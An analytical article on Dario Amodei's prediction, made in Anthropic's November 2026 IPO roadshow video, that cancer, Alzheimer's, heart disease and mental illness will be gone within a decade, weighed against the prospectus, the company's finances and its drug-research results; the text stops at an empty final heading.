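# Dario Amodei's disease-cure prediction in Anthropic's IPO roadshow video: what was said and how to judge it

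## The offering, the video and Amodei's exact words

Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. On 10 November, as the sales campaign opened, it published a 42-minute video for prospective investors. In it, chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Doctors and drug company executives soon replied that medicine could not move that fast. Some critics objected as much to the setting as to the forecast, because Amodei was asking investors for tens of billions of dollars.

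Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 after disagreements over how to build AI. They launched Anthropic four weeks later, according to Digital Journal's *Five things to know about Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal* that the company had $17 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $536 million in the quarter before the offering.

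### How the shares reached the market

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. In the United States, the company starts by filing a registration statement, usually Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Most of the statement is the prospectus, which goes to investors and covers the business, its finances, the terms of the sale and the risks of buying.

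On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft, as companies may do before filing publicly. It had not yet set a price or number of shares. The public filing followed on 26 October, and its cover still left those figures blank, with a warning that the information was incomplete and might change. SEC staff review such filings and can ask for more disclosure, but the agency does not endorse the shares or vouch for the document's accuracy. The cover carries a notice to that effect, and it is a crime to tell investors otherwise.

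The roadshow comes next. The company and its banks give presentations to possible buyers, mainly institutional investors such as pension funds and mutual funds, before fixing the price. The company names a price range and the banks collect orders, but no shares can be sold until the SEC declares the registration statement effective.

The banks in this process are the underwriters. They advise on the price range, record investors' orders and help set the offer price, at which the shares are sold in the IPO. They then buy the shares from the company at a discount to that price and resell them at the full price. The discount is their pay, so they have their own stake in how well the pitch goes. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led a group of 22 banks on this offering. Another member, JPMorgan Chase, hosted an event at which Amodei spoke with the bank's chief, Jamie Dimon, according to Digital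 Journal's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026).

Underwriters usually also get an over-allotment option, which lets them sell extra shares if demand is strong. Anthropic set this option at 15% of the offering, for 30 days.

When the roadshow began on 10 November, Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration statement effective, and Anthropic (2026) priced a larger offering of 980 million shares at $83, $5 above the top of the range. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol "ANT". The sale closed the next day, and Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had by then fully exercised their option to buy additional shares.

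| | Launch, 10 November | Pricing, 18 November | Closing, 20 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in the offering | 825,000,000 | 980,000,000 | 1,127,000,000 |
| Sold by Anthropic itself | 801,351,354 | 956,351,354 | 1,103,351,354 |
| Sold by existing holders | 23,648,646 | 23,648,646 | 23,648,646 |
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 | $83 |
| Total value | $57.75bn to $64.35bn | $81.34bn | $93.54bn |
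| Banks' option on more shares | 123,750,000 | 147,000,000 | used in full |

Reports give several totals for the offering, most of them correct. The offering as priced was $81 billion. *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) uses that figure and puts the company's own share at $79.38 billion before fees, which matches the share count. Including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy brings the total to about $93.5 billion. Also including a separate private sale of $26 billion in non-voting shares to seven companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, brings it to $119.5 billion. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

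Deutscher mistakenly valued the over-allotment shares at $965 million at the top of the range. At $78 each, the 123.75 million shares come to about $9.65 billion, so the decimal point is one place off. Deutscher's report also identifies the existing holders as the seven co-founders, including Amodei, and says each is due to make $250 million. That figure is exactly right if they split the shares equally and sell at $74, the midpoint of the range. At the final price of $83, each would make about $280 million before fees.

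### The video

Anthropic posted the video on its website on the day the roadshow began, as Yicai's *Anthropic发布IPO路演视频* (2026) noted. Another report, published afterwards, dates the release to the following day, but clips were already on X on the evening of 10 November. US securities law has specific rules for a recording that anyone can watch, as distinct from a closed meeting with fund managers.

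On Anthropic's website for the offering, the video appears between a letter from the founders and a page of financial highlights, above the formal documents and a legal notice. Most of its eleven chapters have ordinary business titles, such as "Product and platform", "Approach to compute" and "Financial model". Three are named after corporate customers, including the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb. No chapter title mentions curing disease, and the prediction takes up a few seconds of a presentation that is mostly about selling AI to companies.

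### What Amodei said

The wording of Amodei's prediction comes from press reports of the video and from one viewer's transcription of the clip. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the sentence about disease in full, and the wording is identical in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Amodei began "if today we look at things like", named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, and finished "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade."

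Only one of the four items he named, Alzheimer's, is a single disease. Cancer is hundreds of diseases with different causes and treatments. Heart disease includes clogged arteries, weak heart muscle, faulty valves and defects present from birth, and mental illness ranges from anxiety to schizophrenia. Amodei made no exceptions within these groups (he did not say "most cancers"), and "things like" suggests that the four are examples from a longer list. Read literally, the prediction fails if even one common cancer is still killing people at the deadline.

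"Less than a decade" means the diseases would have to be gone by November 2036 at the latest. Amodei said "will be" rather than the more cautious "could be" or "may be", and his only hedge was "I think". He put it between "in" and "less than a decade", so the most natural reading is that he was unsure of the date and not of the outcome, though a listener could fairly take it to cover the whole sentence. Either way, "I think" marks the statement as his opinion but doesn't show how confident he is, and he gave no probability.

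"Relics of the past" is the strongest part of the prediction, and it means a good deal more than "treatable" or "curable". HIV is treatable because drugs suppress the virus for life, though they don't remove it. Tuberculosis has been curable for some seventy years, yet it still kills more than a million people a year because many patients get the drugs late or never and new people keep catching it. Smallpox is a relic, with its last natural case in 1977, almost two centuries after the first vaccine.

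So a disease can be curable for decades without becoming a relic. To become one, it needs either a treatment that works on nearly every form of it and reaches nearly everyone who has it, or something that prevents people from falling ill. Amodei could also have meant something softer, like the status of polio in rich countries, where the once-feared disease is no longer part of ordinary life, though it persists elsewhere. This is probably the fairest way to interpret a figure of speech in a spoken presentation. Even this would require much more than inventing good drugs by 2036. The drugs would also have to be in wide use by then, and the number of sick people would have to have fallen drastically.

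The sentence also leaves out who or what will do this, with no mention of AI, Anthropic or Claude. Anyone watching an Anthropic sales video would have credited the feat to AI developers, but the wording makes no promise about an Anthropic product.

### Where the "if" belongs

In the same passage, Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", in which humanity solves problems that have eluded it for millennia. If that condition also applies to his sentence about disease, he was saying that the diseases will disappear if AI development goes well, which is a much more careful claim than his critics acknowledged.

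As reported, the condition in the "age of miracles" remark does not apply to the prediction about disease. Constantin and TechSpot both present the remark as a separate sentence that Amodei "added" after the one about disease. The condition applies to that sentence's own main clause, which uses the weaker verb "can". The disease sentence also opens with an "if", but "if today we look at" only introduces examples.

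The order of the sentences is less certain than these two reports suggest. In *Disease relics*, Reece (2026) transcribed the clip on the day it appeared. In that transcript, the sentence right after the disease sentence is about how the company that "gets the risks right" will also be the one that society trusts and that has the "license to operate". The transcript does not include the phrase "age of miracles". Whoever made the clip may have cut it, Reece may have left it out, or Amodei may have said it earlier.

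The last possibility would help him somewhat. A speaker who first says that we can create an age of miracles if we do this right, and then turns to cancer and Alzheimer's, could be giving examples of the miracles, and the audience would apply the condition to them. In the reverse order, the condition comes too late to soften the prediction. The disease prediction is not grammatically conditional in either order, so a defender can claim at most that the surrounding passage was. The remark about risks doesn't supply the condition either, because it makes public trust in a company, not the end of the diseases, depend on safety.

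### How the clip spread

Far more people probably saw the remark on X than watched 42 minutes of investor material. An account called NIK posted the clip on the evening of 10 November. When the AI critic Gary Marcus reproduced the post two days later, it had 2.45 million views and 13,300 likes (Marcus 2026, *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*). That figure doesn't count individual people, and many views last only a second or two as someone scrolls past. But this was one of several posts, and those quoting it also drew large audiences. The virologist Angela Rasmussen's had 265,000 views, and the cardiologist Eric Topol's, posted less than five hours after the clip, had 126,000.

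The clip spread with a caption by NIK, who wrote that Amodei predicted the four diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years" and added "ACCELERATE", a slogan of people who want faster AI development. NIK left out "I think", which made Amodei sound surer than he was, and replaced "relics of the past" with "cured", a weaker claim. The clip appeared without the rest of the presentation or the legal notice and prospectus links that surround the video on Anthropic's site.

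Some news outlets made Amodei's prediction stronger than it was, and others made it weaker. TechSpot's headline had him promising that AI "will eliminate" cancer and Alzheimer's. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) replaced his words with the weaker "could help cure," a claim that hardly anyone in medicine would dispute.

Some of the dispute that followed was therefore about the caption's paraphrase. Topol quoted NIK's post and said that curing all these diseases in the next ten years was impossible. But Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug maker Eli Lilly, also thought the prediction unlikely, and he was answering a post by the journalist Meg Tirrell that quoted Amodei's sentence accurately, including "I think".

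## How the prediction served the pitch to investors

Press reports of the video focused on the disease prediction and left out who speaks besides Amodei and how the time is divided between products, finances, safety and medicine. The chapter list allows only a rough estimate. The eleven chapters in the 42-minute video average just under four minutes each, so the three about customers would take more than eleven minutes if they were of average length.

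One of the three customers is Bristol Myers Squibb, so medicine probably came up at more length there, as a market for software. Fierce Pharma's *BMS taps Anthropic’s Claude for enterprise-wide AI adoption* describes an agreement to give Claude to more than 30,000 of the drug maker's employees for research, manufacturing and commercial work. Investors can check that kind of claim against contracts and revenue, but they will have to wait until the 2030s to check Amodei's prediction.

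Deutscher reported that the products Anthropic launched the same day were for office work: an assistant for video meetings, a digital whiteboard and a spreadsheet editor. Medicine was therefore a side topic in the sales campaign, and the disease prediction mattered mainly because of the argument Amodei attached to it.

### From curing disease to a "license to operate"

In Reece's transcript, Amodei goes straight from discussing disease to describing the company that "gets the risks right" and so has the "license to operate". He adds that society will believe this company "can build the benefits in the right way".

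The phrase "social license to operate" comes from mining. Executives began using it in the late 1990s because a government permit did not stop angry neighbours from blocking the road to a mine. A company had a social license if its neighbours tolerated it, and it could lose that license suddenly.

Applied to AI, the argument goes roughly like this. AI could bring benefits as large as the end of major diseases, but it can also do serious harm, so frightened voters and governments may restrict it. A company will need their trust to build the most powerful systems and use them in fields as sensitive as medicine. They will trust the company that handles the risks best, and that company will win business its competitors can't get.

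If this is right, safety work is a good investment. Shareholders would normally see months of extra testing, or a decision to hold a model back, as money spent for other people's benefit. Amodei told them that the spending buys access to a market, and the disease prediction gave them an idea of how valuable that market could be.

Anthropic's own biology products offer some support. A model that is good at designing medicines may also be good at designing weapons, so Anthropic restricts what its models will do in biology. Its Life Sciences Verification Program lets organisations it trusts use its strongest models under looser restrictions. If Anthropic can distinguish drug makers from people who want to cause harm, it can sell the drug makers a more capable product.

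But people may not judge each AI company separately when deciding whom to trust. The Chernobyl accident damaged the prospects of nuclear operators who had nothing to do with it, and a disaster caused by one AI developer could do the same to the others. Reece called Amodei's argument the most compelling justification of Anthropic's approach he had seen, but feared that so much "doom and gloom" would leave users trusting no AI company at all.

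The other difficulty is that a company under pressure from rivals can't wait long for public trust. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic conceded part of the problem in its prospectus, writing that limiting AI's harms is "to some degree in tension" with the natural incentives of a for-profit company (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*). In the video, Amodei makes the two sound much easier to combine.

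### The conversation with Jamie Dimon

Amodei also used safety as a selling point at the JPMorgan event. Digital Journal reported that he told Dimon "We're very paranoid" about AI safety, and its headline described him as selling investors on safety and a "no jerks" culture. Both are arguments about how the company is run. Careful management makes a ruinous accident less likely, and a pleasant workplace helps keep researchers whom competitors would like to hire.

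In the video, Amodei connected safety with what society stands to gain, and in his appearance with Dimon, he presented it as a habit of the company. He was unlikely to face hard questions about the argument in either setting, because Anthropic made the video itself and Dimon's bank was earning fees from the share sale.

### The finances behind the pitch

Anthropic had a strong case to make to investors even without the disease-cure prediction. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about seven times its revenue in all of 2025, according to Deutscher. Its third-quarter operating loss of $536 million was about 3% of its $17 billion in sales, which is small for a company growing so fast.

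Mowshowitz gives a more favorable figure for the same quarter, an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which would be a profit of about $1.85 billion. Both numbers can be right, because adjusted figures usually leave out share-based pay and some other costs. Here the excluded items would come to about $2.4 billion.

The filing also showed a loss of around $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to accounting. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and as the shares gained value it had to record a higher cost for the notes, though no cash left the company. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it.

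Anthropic's future bills are much larger. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is nearly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can pay for that only if it keeps growing quickly.

Goldman Sachs, which was selling the shares as a lead underwriter, reportedly forecasts that Anthropic's revenue will grow from about $52 billion in 2026 to over $520 billion by 2030. That requires growth of nearly 80% a year for four years. Revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter alone, so the forecast assumes a sharp slowdown, but it is still extremely ambitious because few companies have ever had that much revenue in a year. Goldman also reportedly expects positive free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, by 2030. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic already had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half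 of 2026, so Goldman is either using a stricter measure or expecting very heavy spending in between.

### How much of the revenue comes from medicine

Coverage of the offering includes no figure for medicine's share of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic has no drug on sale, so it certainly earns nothing from cures, and whatever it earns from medicine comes from selling software and services to organisations in the field. Anthropic lists its industry code on the cover of its registration statement as 7372, the code for packaged software.

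The Bristol Myers Squibb agreement allows a rough estimate. If the drug maker pays an average of $500 a month for each of 30,000 employees, which would be generous for a workforce that includes sales and factory staff, Anthropic would receive $180 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Twenty customers of that size would bring in around 5%. The true share could be higher if researchers run Claude on very large jobs, but it is probably a few percent at most.

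Most of the money comes from elsewhere, above all from programming. Before the public filing, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put Claude Code's share of the business market for AI coding at 54%. It called Anthropic's dependence on coding a risk, because if that market stopped growing or split up, revenue would narrow before the company had found new sources. A company in that position has good reason to show investors another large market, and medicine is an obvious one.

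### What Anthropic is doing in medicine

The main product is Claude Science, a set of AI tools for researchers that Anthropic launched on 30 June 2026. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk agreed in September to use it as part of a plan to become "the world’s most AI-driven healthcare company", according to *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026).

Anthropic has also bought biotech companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* reported that it paid that amount for Coefficient Bio, which had fewer than ten people. It later bought Mithril Medicine, which consisted of its founder, Cody Tranbarger. The $400 million for Coefficient Bio is about 0.3% of the cash Mowshowitz counted.

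In September the company confirmed that it had a wet lab (a lab for experiments with real biological material) in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said that laboratory work is still the final test in biology and will be "for a while", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Built Its Reputation On AI Software* (2026). That is a more patient view than Amodei's. A spokesperson said the lab was not specifically for discovering drugs.

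*Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to have Claude control robots in the lab. It also reports that in tests, Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, designed 12 molecules meant to attach tightly to a protein, an early step in making many drugs. Half of them succeeded, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. Twelve is a small number, and a molecule that attaches well can still fail as a medicine because it is toxic or never reaches the right tissue.

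Another result has been harder to assess. In September, Anthropic announced that AI agents at its biology lab had found an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses. Hunt (2026) reported the dispute that followed in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic was apparently referring to this finding when it told investors in the prospectus about a "molecular machine" that might be useful for gene editing. Such a tool could be valuable, but it would be many steps away from a cure.

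### The October update

The fullest evidence of progress appeared in Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, two weeks before the video. In it, the company described its work with six partner organisations and its own drug programmes, and said it planned to expand both. The results below come from 龙's detailed Chinese account of the update, *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*.

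| Partner | What Claude worked on | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generate Biomedicines | Part of the genetic instructions for a cancer therapy | One design about 70% shorter than the standard, with about ten times as many receptors on the immune cells |
| Divergence Labs | Antibodies against food allergy | About 35,000 designs in a month; three beat the standard drug at one task in early screening |
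| BigHat Biosciences | Improving candidate drug molecules | About 1,010 variants tested in ten weeks; the best attached more than ten times as tightly |
| Enveda | Checking manufacturing documents and drafting regulatory ones | Review time down from over 25 hours to under 3 |
| The Column Group | Judging which biological targets are worth pursuing | 45 pairings of a target and a disease assessed |
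| Bristol Myers Squibb | Planning early clinical trials | A first analysis from one prompt, which would take staff days |

The Generate project concerns CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells, have them engineered to recognise a cancer, and put them back. The therapy works against some blood cancers but has worked less well against solid tumours, which Generate is trying to change. In laboratory tests, cells with the new design killed tumour cells more effectively and stayed active longer. This is useful work on a hard problem, but it addresses only one component of one type of therapy.

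*Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an 89% time saving on paperwork at Enveda, a drug company. Across 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven that they had missed. It also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, which usually takes people about three months. Enveda's chemists had been spending up to three quarters of their time on documents, so savings like these matter to a drug company, but they don't show whether its drugs work.

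All the results about the therapies themselves come from the laboratory, not from patients. Of the four disease groups Amodei named, cancer is the only one that clearly appears in these results.

Anthropic's own most advanced programme came with Mithril and targets a rare childhood form of muscular dystrophy, a group of inherited muscle-wasting diseases. Amodei didn't name this disease in his prediction. Tranbarger used Claude to arrange contracts, shipments and experiments with 11 outside laboratories, and took a candidate therapy from an idea to tests in mice in under 18 months. The early results were positive. If the therapy keeps doing well, human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest, about a fifth of the way through Amodei's decade.

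It is less clear who would run those trials. In September International Business Times reported that Anthropic planned to stay out of clinical trials and do only preclinical work, the stage before testing in people. But the October update said Claude would also be involved in human trials, and gave the 2028 date for a therapy Anthropic owned. The company may have changed its plans, but more likely it wants Claude to help plan and analyse trials while a partner runs them and takes legal responsibility. It already has this arrangement with Bristol Myers Squibb.

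### How medicine could make money

The day after trading began, CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* described curing disease as the company's plan for sustaining growth and becoming profitable. Experts told CBS that Claude Science could open up lucrative business. They seem right about the software, but CBS's description of the company's whole plan gives medicine too much weight, considering how little Anthropic probably earns from it now.

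Software sales are the most likely source of income. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* cites estimates by Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, that big drug companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development, and that AI could raise the share of drug candidates that succeed from 8% to 16%. A company with that success rate would need half as many attempts per approved drug, so it could afford to pay a lot for the tools. The Next Web expects the owner of whichever AI model drug makers build into their research to earn large, recurring revenue.

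Competitors are also working on medicine. Google DeepMind's offshoot Isomorphic Labs designs its own drugs, OpenAI works with Moderna on cancer vaccines, and the chip maker Nvidia has a $1 billion partnership with Eli Lilly, whose chief executive doubted Amodei's prediction.

Even if Anthropic collected a tenth of all that research spending, which would be a very large share for one supplier, it would earn $15 billion to $20 billion a year. That is only 3% to 4% of the $520 billion in Goldman's forecast.

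The other route is licensing. Deutscher inferred that Anthropic might license its discoveries to drug companies because it told Reuters that it was not "competing with pharma and biotech companies". A hugely successful drug with sales of $10 billion a year would earn Anthropic $1 billion a year at a 10% royalty. Anthropic would need dozens of such drugs for royalties to make up a tenth of the revenue that Goldman forecasts. It could keep far more by developing and selling medicines itself, but it would then have to pay for the trials and compete with drug companies, which it says it isn't doing.

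Anthropic has said that its in-house programmes will target diseases that drug companies neglect because there is too little money in them. That neglect is a good reason for a public benefit corporation to take them on, but shareholders are unlikely to make much profit from the work.

### What the prediction was for

The disease prediction could plausibly have helped the pitch by pointing investors to a future source of revenue, showing them that Anthropic's mission was sincere, or giving them a reason to accept the dangers of AI.

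The prediction probably helped the share price more by suggesting how capable AI would become than by raising hopes of revenue from drugs. Amodei named no product in it, and the sums above suggest that medicine would remain a small part of the business even if things went very well. But investors may have taken the prediction as a sign of broader ability, since an AI that could end cancer could presumably also do most of what lawyers, engineers and accountants do. At $1.5 trillion, they were paying about 22 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, a price that makes sense only if AI takes over a large part of the world's skilled work.

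The mission matters more to buyers of these shares than to most shareholders, because the buyers get so little control. One special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the directors. Anyone who invests on those terms has to believe that the people in charge mean what they say. The rare-disease programmes are decent evidence that they do, since Anthropic chose work with little profit in it. The prediction adds nothing to this evidence, because Anthropic gave up nothing to make it. Amodei had come close to this point himself in August. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered.

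The third account, that the prediction was a reason to accept the dangers, fits the passage best. In the clip, Amodei moved directly from the diseases to the risks, and then to public trust. PBS News' *Anthropic says risks for investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026) reports that two weeks earlier Anthropic had given investors a list of ways its technology could go wrong, including cyberattacks and the spread of dangerous misinformation. A company that admits to such dangers has to explain why it should be allowed to continue, and the prospect of ending cancer is about the strongest reason it could give.

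Lloyd Price of Nelson Advisors, a firm that advises on health deals, had already said in Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) that the move into life sciences was partly a "hearts-and-minds play", as well as a way to find new revenue. He thought real medical advances could lead people to see AI as an essential utility instead of a threat to security and the environment.

Price was talking about real advances, though, not predictions. If people hear Amodei's prediction as a sales line, Anthropic could lose some of the trust his argument depends on. He seems to have known this. *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"* (박, 2026) reports that he said in August that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and that the way to persuade sceptics was to actually cure it.

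## Comparing the video with the prospectus and Amodei's other statements

Two weeks before the video came out, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus what it expects AI to do for medicine. Lawyers for a company and its banks check the prospectus line by line, and it is the document that carries the most legal weight. Amodei is also answerable for it, because US law requires a chief executive to sign the registration statement. Readers can test a line from an IPO video by comparing it with the sentence in the prospectus on the same subject.

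### The written version

The sentence on medicine is known from people who quoted it. According to Turner, Anthropic wrote that it believes AI will "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". The sentence continues "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia" and lists five examples, starting with cancer.

In that sentence, Anthropic wrote that AI "will" speed up research and presented cures as a possible result. In the video, Amodei said the diseases themselves "will" disappear.

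Turner also quotes Anthropic as writing that AI, "if managed well", could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". The condition plainly applies to the cures, unlike the condition in Amodei's "age of miracles" remark. "Within reach" is also a modest phrase, since a cure can be within reach for years before any patient gets it.

| | Prospectus | Video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty | AI "will" speed up research, "potentially" curing diseases | The diseases "will be" relics, softened only by "I think" |
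| Deadline | None in the passages that Turner and CBS News quote | "Less than a decade" |
| Diseases | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and major infectious diseases | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness |
| Outcome | Cures | Diseases that belong to the past |
| Who does the curing | AI, by speeding up research | Amodei named no one |

The most important difference is that Amodei gave a deadline. His prediction will be right or wrong by November 2036, which makes it more useful as a forecast but much riskier as a statement to investors. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus only that cures were possible, so that sentence will still be defensible if nobody has cured any of these diseases by 2050.

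The prospectus probably contains no date for cures. Mowshowitz went through the full text and listed ten takeaways, none of them about medicine, and such a reader is very unlikely to have passed over a date for the end of cancer.

Unlike Amodei in the video, Anthropic left mental illness out of its list of diseases in the prospectus and included rare genetic diseases and infectious diseases. The company's most advanced drug programme is for a rare genetic disease, and infectious diseases have the best record of disappearing, so the written list is closer both to Anthropic's work and to medical history. Mental illness is arguably the worst candidate for a "relic", since doctors diagnose it mostly from symptoms and often can't say what causes it.

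The prospectus and the video differ less on who would cure the diseases. Anthropic credited the progress to AI in general rather than to Claude, and Amodei didn't credit it to anyone in the video. Elsewhere in the filing, the company cautiously claims some discoveries of its own. It says the "molecular machine" that it found with Claude "might have the potential" to become a new tool, "perhaps for gene editing". The filing uses three hedges about something Anthropic had already found, while Amodei used only "I think" when he predicted the end of four groups of diseases.

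Amodei seems to have drawn on the same material as the prospectus. Both the video and the prospectus refer to problems that have troubled humanity "for millennia", and three of the four diseases he named appear in the prospectus's list in the same order. If he or a scriptwriter started from the prospectus, someone dropped "potentially" and added a deadline. The similarities could also come from the way he usually talks about medicine.

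### Checking the latest version

A registration statement changes between the first public filing and the sale, so a quotation from October may be out of date by November. Rijo (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, that Anthropic had amended its filing to add third-quarter results and new text about AI safety.

Some numbers in that report differ from those given elsewhere. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion, while Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in the October version. The report's headline gives an operating loss of $567 million, but Deutscher reported $536 million a week later. Either Anthropic revised the figure again or one of the two reporters got it wrong.

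The sentence on medicine seems to have stayed the same as the prospectus was revised. Turner quoted it on 27 October, the day after the first public filing, and CBS News quoted the same words on 20 November, the day after trading began. CBS News may have taken them from the October version, which is still on the SEC's website. If it used the final version, Anthropic kept "potentially" in the prospectus the whole time Amodei was telling investors "will" in the video.

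### The risk factors

The risk factors in a prospectus describe what could go wrong for the company. Anthropic's start on page 26, according to the cover of its registration statement. ABC News reports in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) that they run for about 90 pages, and that Anthropic wrote that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity".

Turner and Mowshowitz both read the filing closely and came away with nearly opposite impressions. Turner contrasted it with "AI as normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. He thought Anthropic was asking investors to believe a much bigger claim, that one technology could both cure diseases and help people make biological weapons. Mowshowitz thought the company was trying to sound as normal as it could while still claiming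 a grand mission. He found only a brief mention of existential risk, in the passive voice, and concluded that Anthropic was downplaying the danger "quite a lot".

The two readers were probably comparing the prospectus with different things. It is extraordinary compared with an ordinary software company's prospectus, but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders have said for years about the dangers of AI. Neither reader suggests that the company undersold the benefits.

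The reported risks are mostly about AI that works and does harm. An investor who wants to check the disease prediction needs warnings that AI might not deliver the medical benefits. A drug company's prospectus usually has pages of warnings that candidates may fail in trials, regulators may refuse approval, and rivals may get there first. It isn't clear from the coverage whether Anthropic included anything similar about its own drug programmes. In 90 pages it very likely did, at least in general terms, but its lawyers may have thought a sentence or two was enough because medicine is such a small part of the business.

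US prospectuses also normally carry a note on forward-looking statements, such as forecasts, plans and expectations. The note typically lists words that mark these statements, such as "believe", "will" and "potentially", and includes a warning that events may turn out differently. All three words appear in Anthropic's sentence on medicine, so a reader of the prospectus would know that the prediction may not come true, but viewers of the clip on X had no such note to guide them.

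### The August post

Amodei conceded in a post on X on 15 August that AI companies had not yet delivered on their "big promises". Constantin reported that in the same post he wrote that saying AI will cure cancer was "more a cliché than it is inspiring", that "most people think it is deceptive", and that the remedy was "actually curing cancer".

The post was about why the public distrusts AI. Constantin cites a Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Amodei denied that his own warnings had caused the distrust. He pointed to his optimistic writing and attributed the distrust to decades of suspicion of corporations, with AI as "just the latest iteration".

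An OpenAI employee replied that drug companies produce medical advances all the time and are still among the least trusted businesses. She expected people to judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, secrecy and who ends up with the money and power. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a longtime critic of Anthropic, answered that the only way forward was to make AI widely available. Constantin called this the argument Anthropic is least comfortable with, which makes sense because the company keeps its models closed and sells access to them.

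The employee's objection is a good one, because most people who take a medicine that works don't come to love the company that charges them for it. Still, a cure for a common cancer would be a much bigger advance than drug companies usually announce, and nobody knows how the public would react.

### Whether the August post contradicts the video

Taken literally, what Amodei wrote in August doesn't contradict the prediction in the video. He wrote that talk of curing cancer fails to persuade people and that AI companies hadn't delivered yet. He could believe both and still expect the four diseases to be gone by 2036. He also wrote that most people find such talk deceptive, but he was describing their opinion and gave no sign that he shared it.

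It is harder to explain why he used the line again. He had called "AI will cure cancer" a cliché, yet in November he made a stronger claim to investors, adding three more groups of diseases and a deadline. One explanation is that he was addressing fund managers, who are paid to think about the next ten years and expect a chief executive to give a view of them, while the general public has heard the promise too often. But anyone could watch the video, and many who saw the clip on X must have been the sceptical people he had written about in August.

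The two statements do conflict on how a company earns trust. In August, Amodei's answer was to deliver the cures first and be believed afterward. His "license to operate" argument puts trust before the benefits. If a company needs trust before it can produce cures, it can't rely on cures to win that trust. He could reply that trust builds in stages, with small results earning enough goodwill for larger projects. That's reasonable, but a promise to end cancer is not a small result, and he didn't make this argument in either statement.

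The August post is most useful as a standard, because Amodei chose it himself and applied it to his own company. The standard is whether patients get better, so a forecast doesn't meet it. On 10 November Anthropic could point to laboratory results, faster paperwork and a therapy that had got only as far as tests in mice. Constantin noticed at the time that the expected price of Anthropic's shares rested almost entirely on what its technology would do later, and that the company was therefore about to ask investors to pay for what its chief executive admitted it had not delivered.

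"Actually curing cancer" is a vague standard, though. Doctors already cure many patients with some cancers, including most men with testicular cancer. Anthropic could help with one rare tumour and claim to have met the standard. A fairer test would be whether a treatment that AI helped to find clearly raises survival in a common cancer, such as lung or bowel cancer. Passing that test would still fall far short of what Amodei predicted in the video.

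### The remarks on 19 November

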